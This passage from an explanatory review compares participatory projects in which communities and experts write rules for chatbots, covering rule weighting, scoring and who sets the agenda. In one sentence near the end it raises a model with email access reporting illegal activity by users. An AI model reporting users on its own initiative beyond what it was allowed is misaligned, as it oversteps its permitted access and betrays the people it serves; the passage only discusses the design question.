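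The experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question, with GPT-4 doing some of the drafting. For each pair of rule and goal, several experts judged whether the rule would help the goal, hurt it or make no difference. A rule's weight w<sub>r</sub> is the share who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the goals. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

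To score a chatbot's answer, GPT-4o rates how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). If that rating is s<sub>r</sub>, the overall score is

Σ w<sub>r</sub>s<sub>r</sub> / Σ w<sub>r</sub>

An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On 65 answers, these scores correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' judgements of how well each answer served the goals. But because the score is an average, an answer that follows nine rules could still score well despite a serious failure, such as leaving out a crisis line. The formula also doesn't account for rules that affect one another.

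Konya and colleagues conclude that the score approximates alignment with what the public wants. But the public approved only the goals, and nobody asked them about the rules or the answers. Experts who share a goal can still disagree about methods, as the PolicyPad groups did over whether a chatbot should act like a therapist.

### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

| Project | People | What they reacted to | Who decided on the rules |
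|---|---|---|---|
| Botender | 31 members of six servers | A bot's replies to invented messages | Members, by vote |
| PolicyCraft | 68 students | Cases of students using AI | Students by vote, then teachers |
| STELA | 44 people from four communities | Sample conversations | Researchers, from people's comments |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Written statements | A consensus score, then researchers' wording |
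| Chain of Alignment | About 600 US adults and seven experts | Proposed goals | Experts |

The projects with the most participants required the least effort from each person. Voting on a statement takes seconds, so a thousand people can take part, but the statements are general. Discussing a conversation in detail produces more specific rules, though only a few people can do it at once.

One objection to the small projects is that their participants don't represent anyone else. Bergman and colleagues concede that their rules aren't exhaustive. They wanted to understand people's reasons rather than estimate how many hold each view, and they expect other researchers to repeat the process with more communities. This is a fair defence of using the rules as a source of ideas, but 11 participants are too few to justify imposing them on all African American users.

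The larger samples also have gaps. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such participants had given poor data in the pilot, and they couldn't balance the sample by race. Representation is much simpler on a small server. The five close friends all wrote their bot's rules, so they didn't need a sample.

Whoever chooses the examples also influences the rules. The STELA researchers tried to limit this by taking themes from outside experts and asking participants what was missing, but they still picked every conversation. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, a third of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They argue that these statements made little difference because participants soon added many more, and they published the data so that others could check. They also dropped the suggestion that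 the AI should report illegal activity, because training on a principle couldn't give the model a way to report anything. A current model with access to email might be able to, which would make the same decision harder to defend.

Botender has no facilitator, and members can write their own cases but rarely did. The case generator also uses a description of the community's general tone, which members can change to get more relevant cases, but none of the six groups did. So one model with the same default description supplied most of the examples for both a research lab and a group of gamers. People seem to accept the examples they get, so the default matters a lot.

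Bergman and colleagues had experts review their rules against legal and human rights standards, which revealed some tensions. They left the resulting changes out of the published rules to stay faithful to the participants, but they think a developer might have to defer to the experts over the community.

One way to handle disagreement is to let each community write its own rules. One Discord server can have a cowboy bot without other servers having to use it. Bergman and colleagues raise the possibility of tuning models to local values, though they leave open how local the rules should be. Separate bots help only if the people who disagree belong to different communities. The server with the cowboy bot had 66 members, and the researchers surveyed only the five who had helped write its rules.
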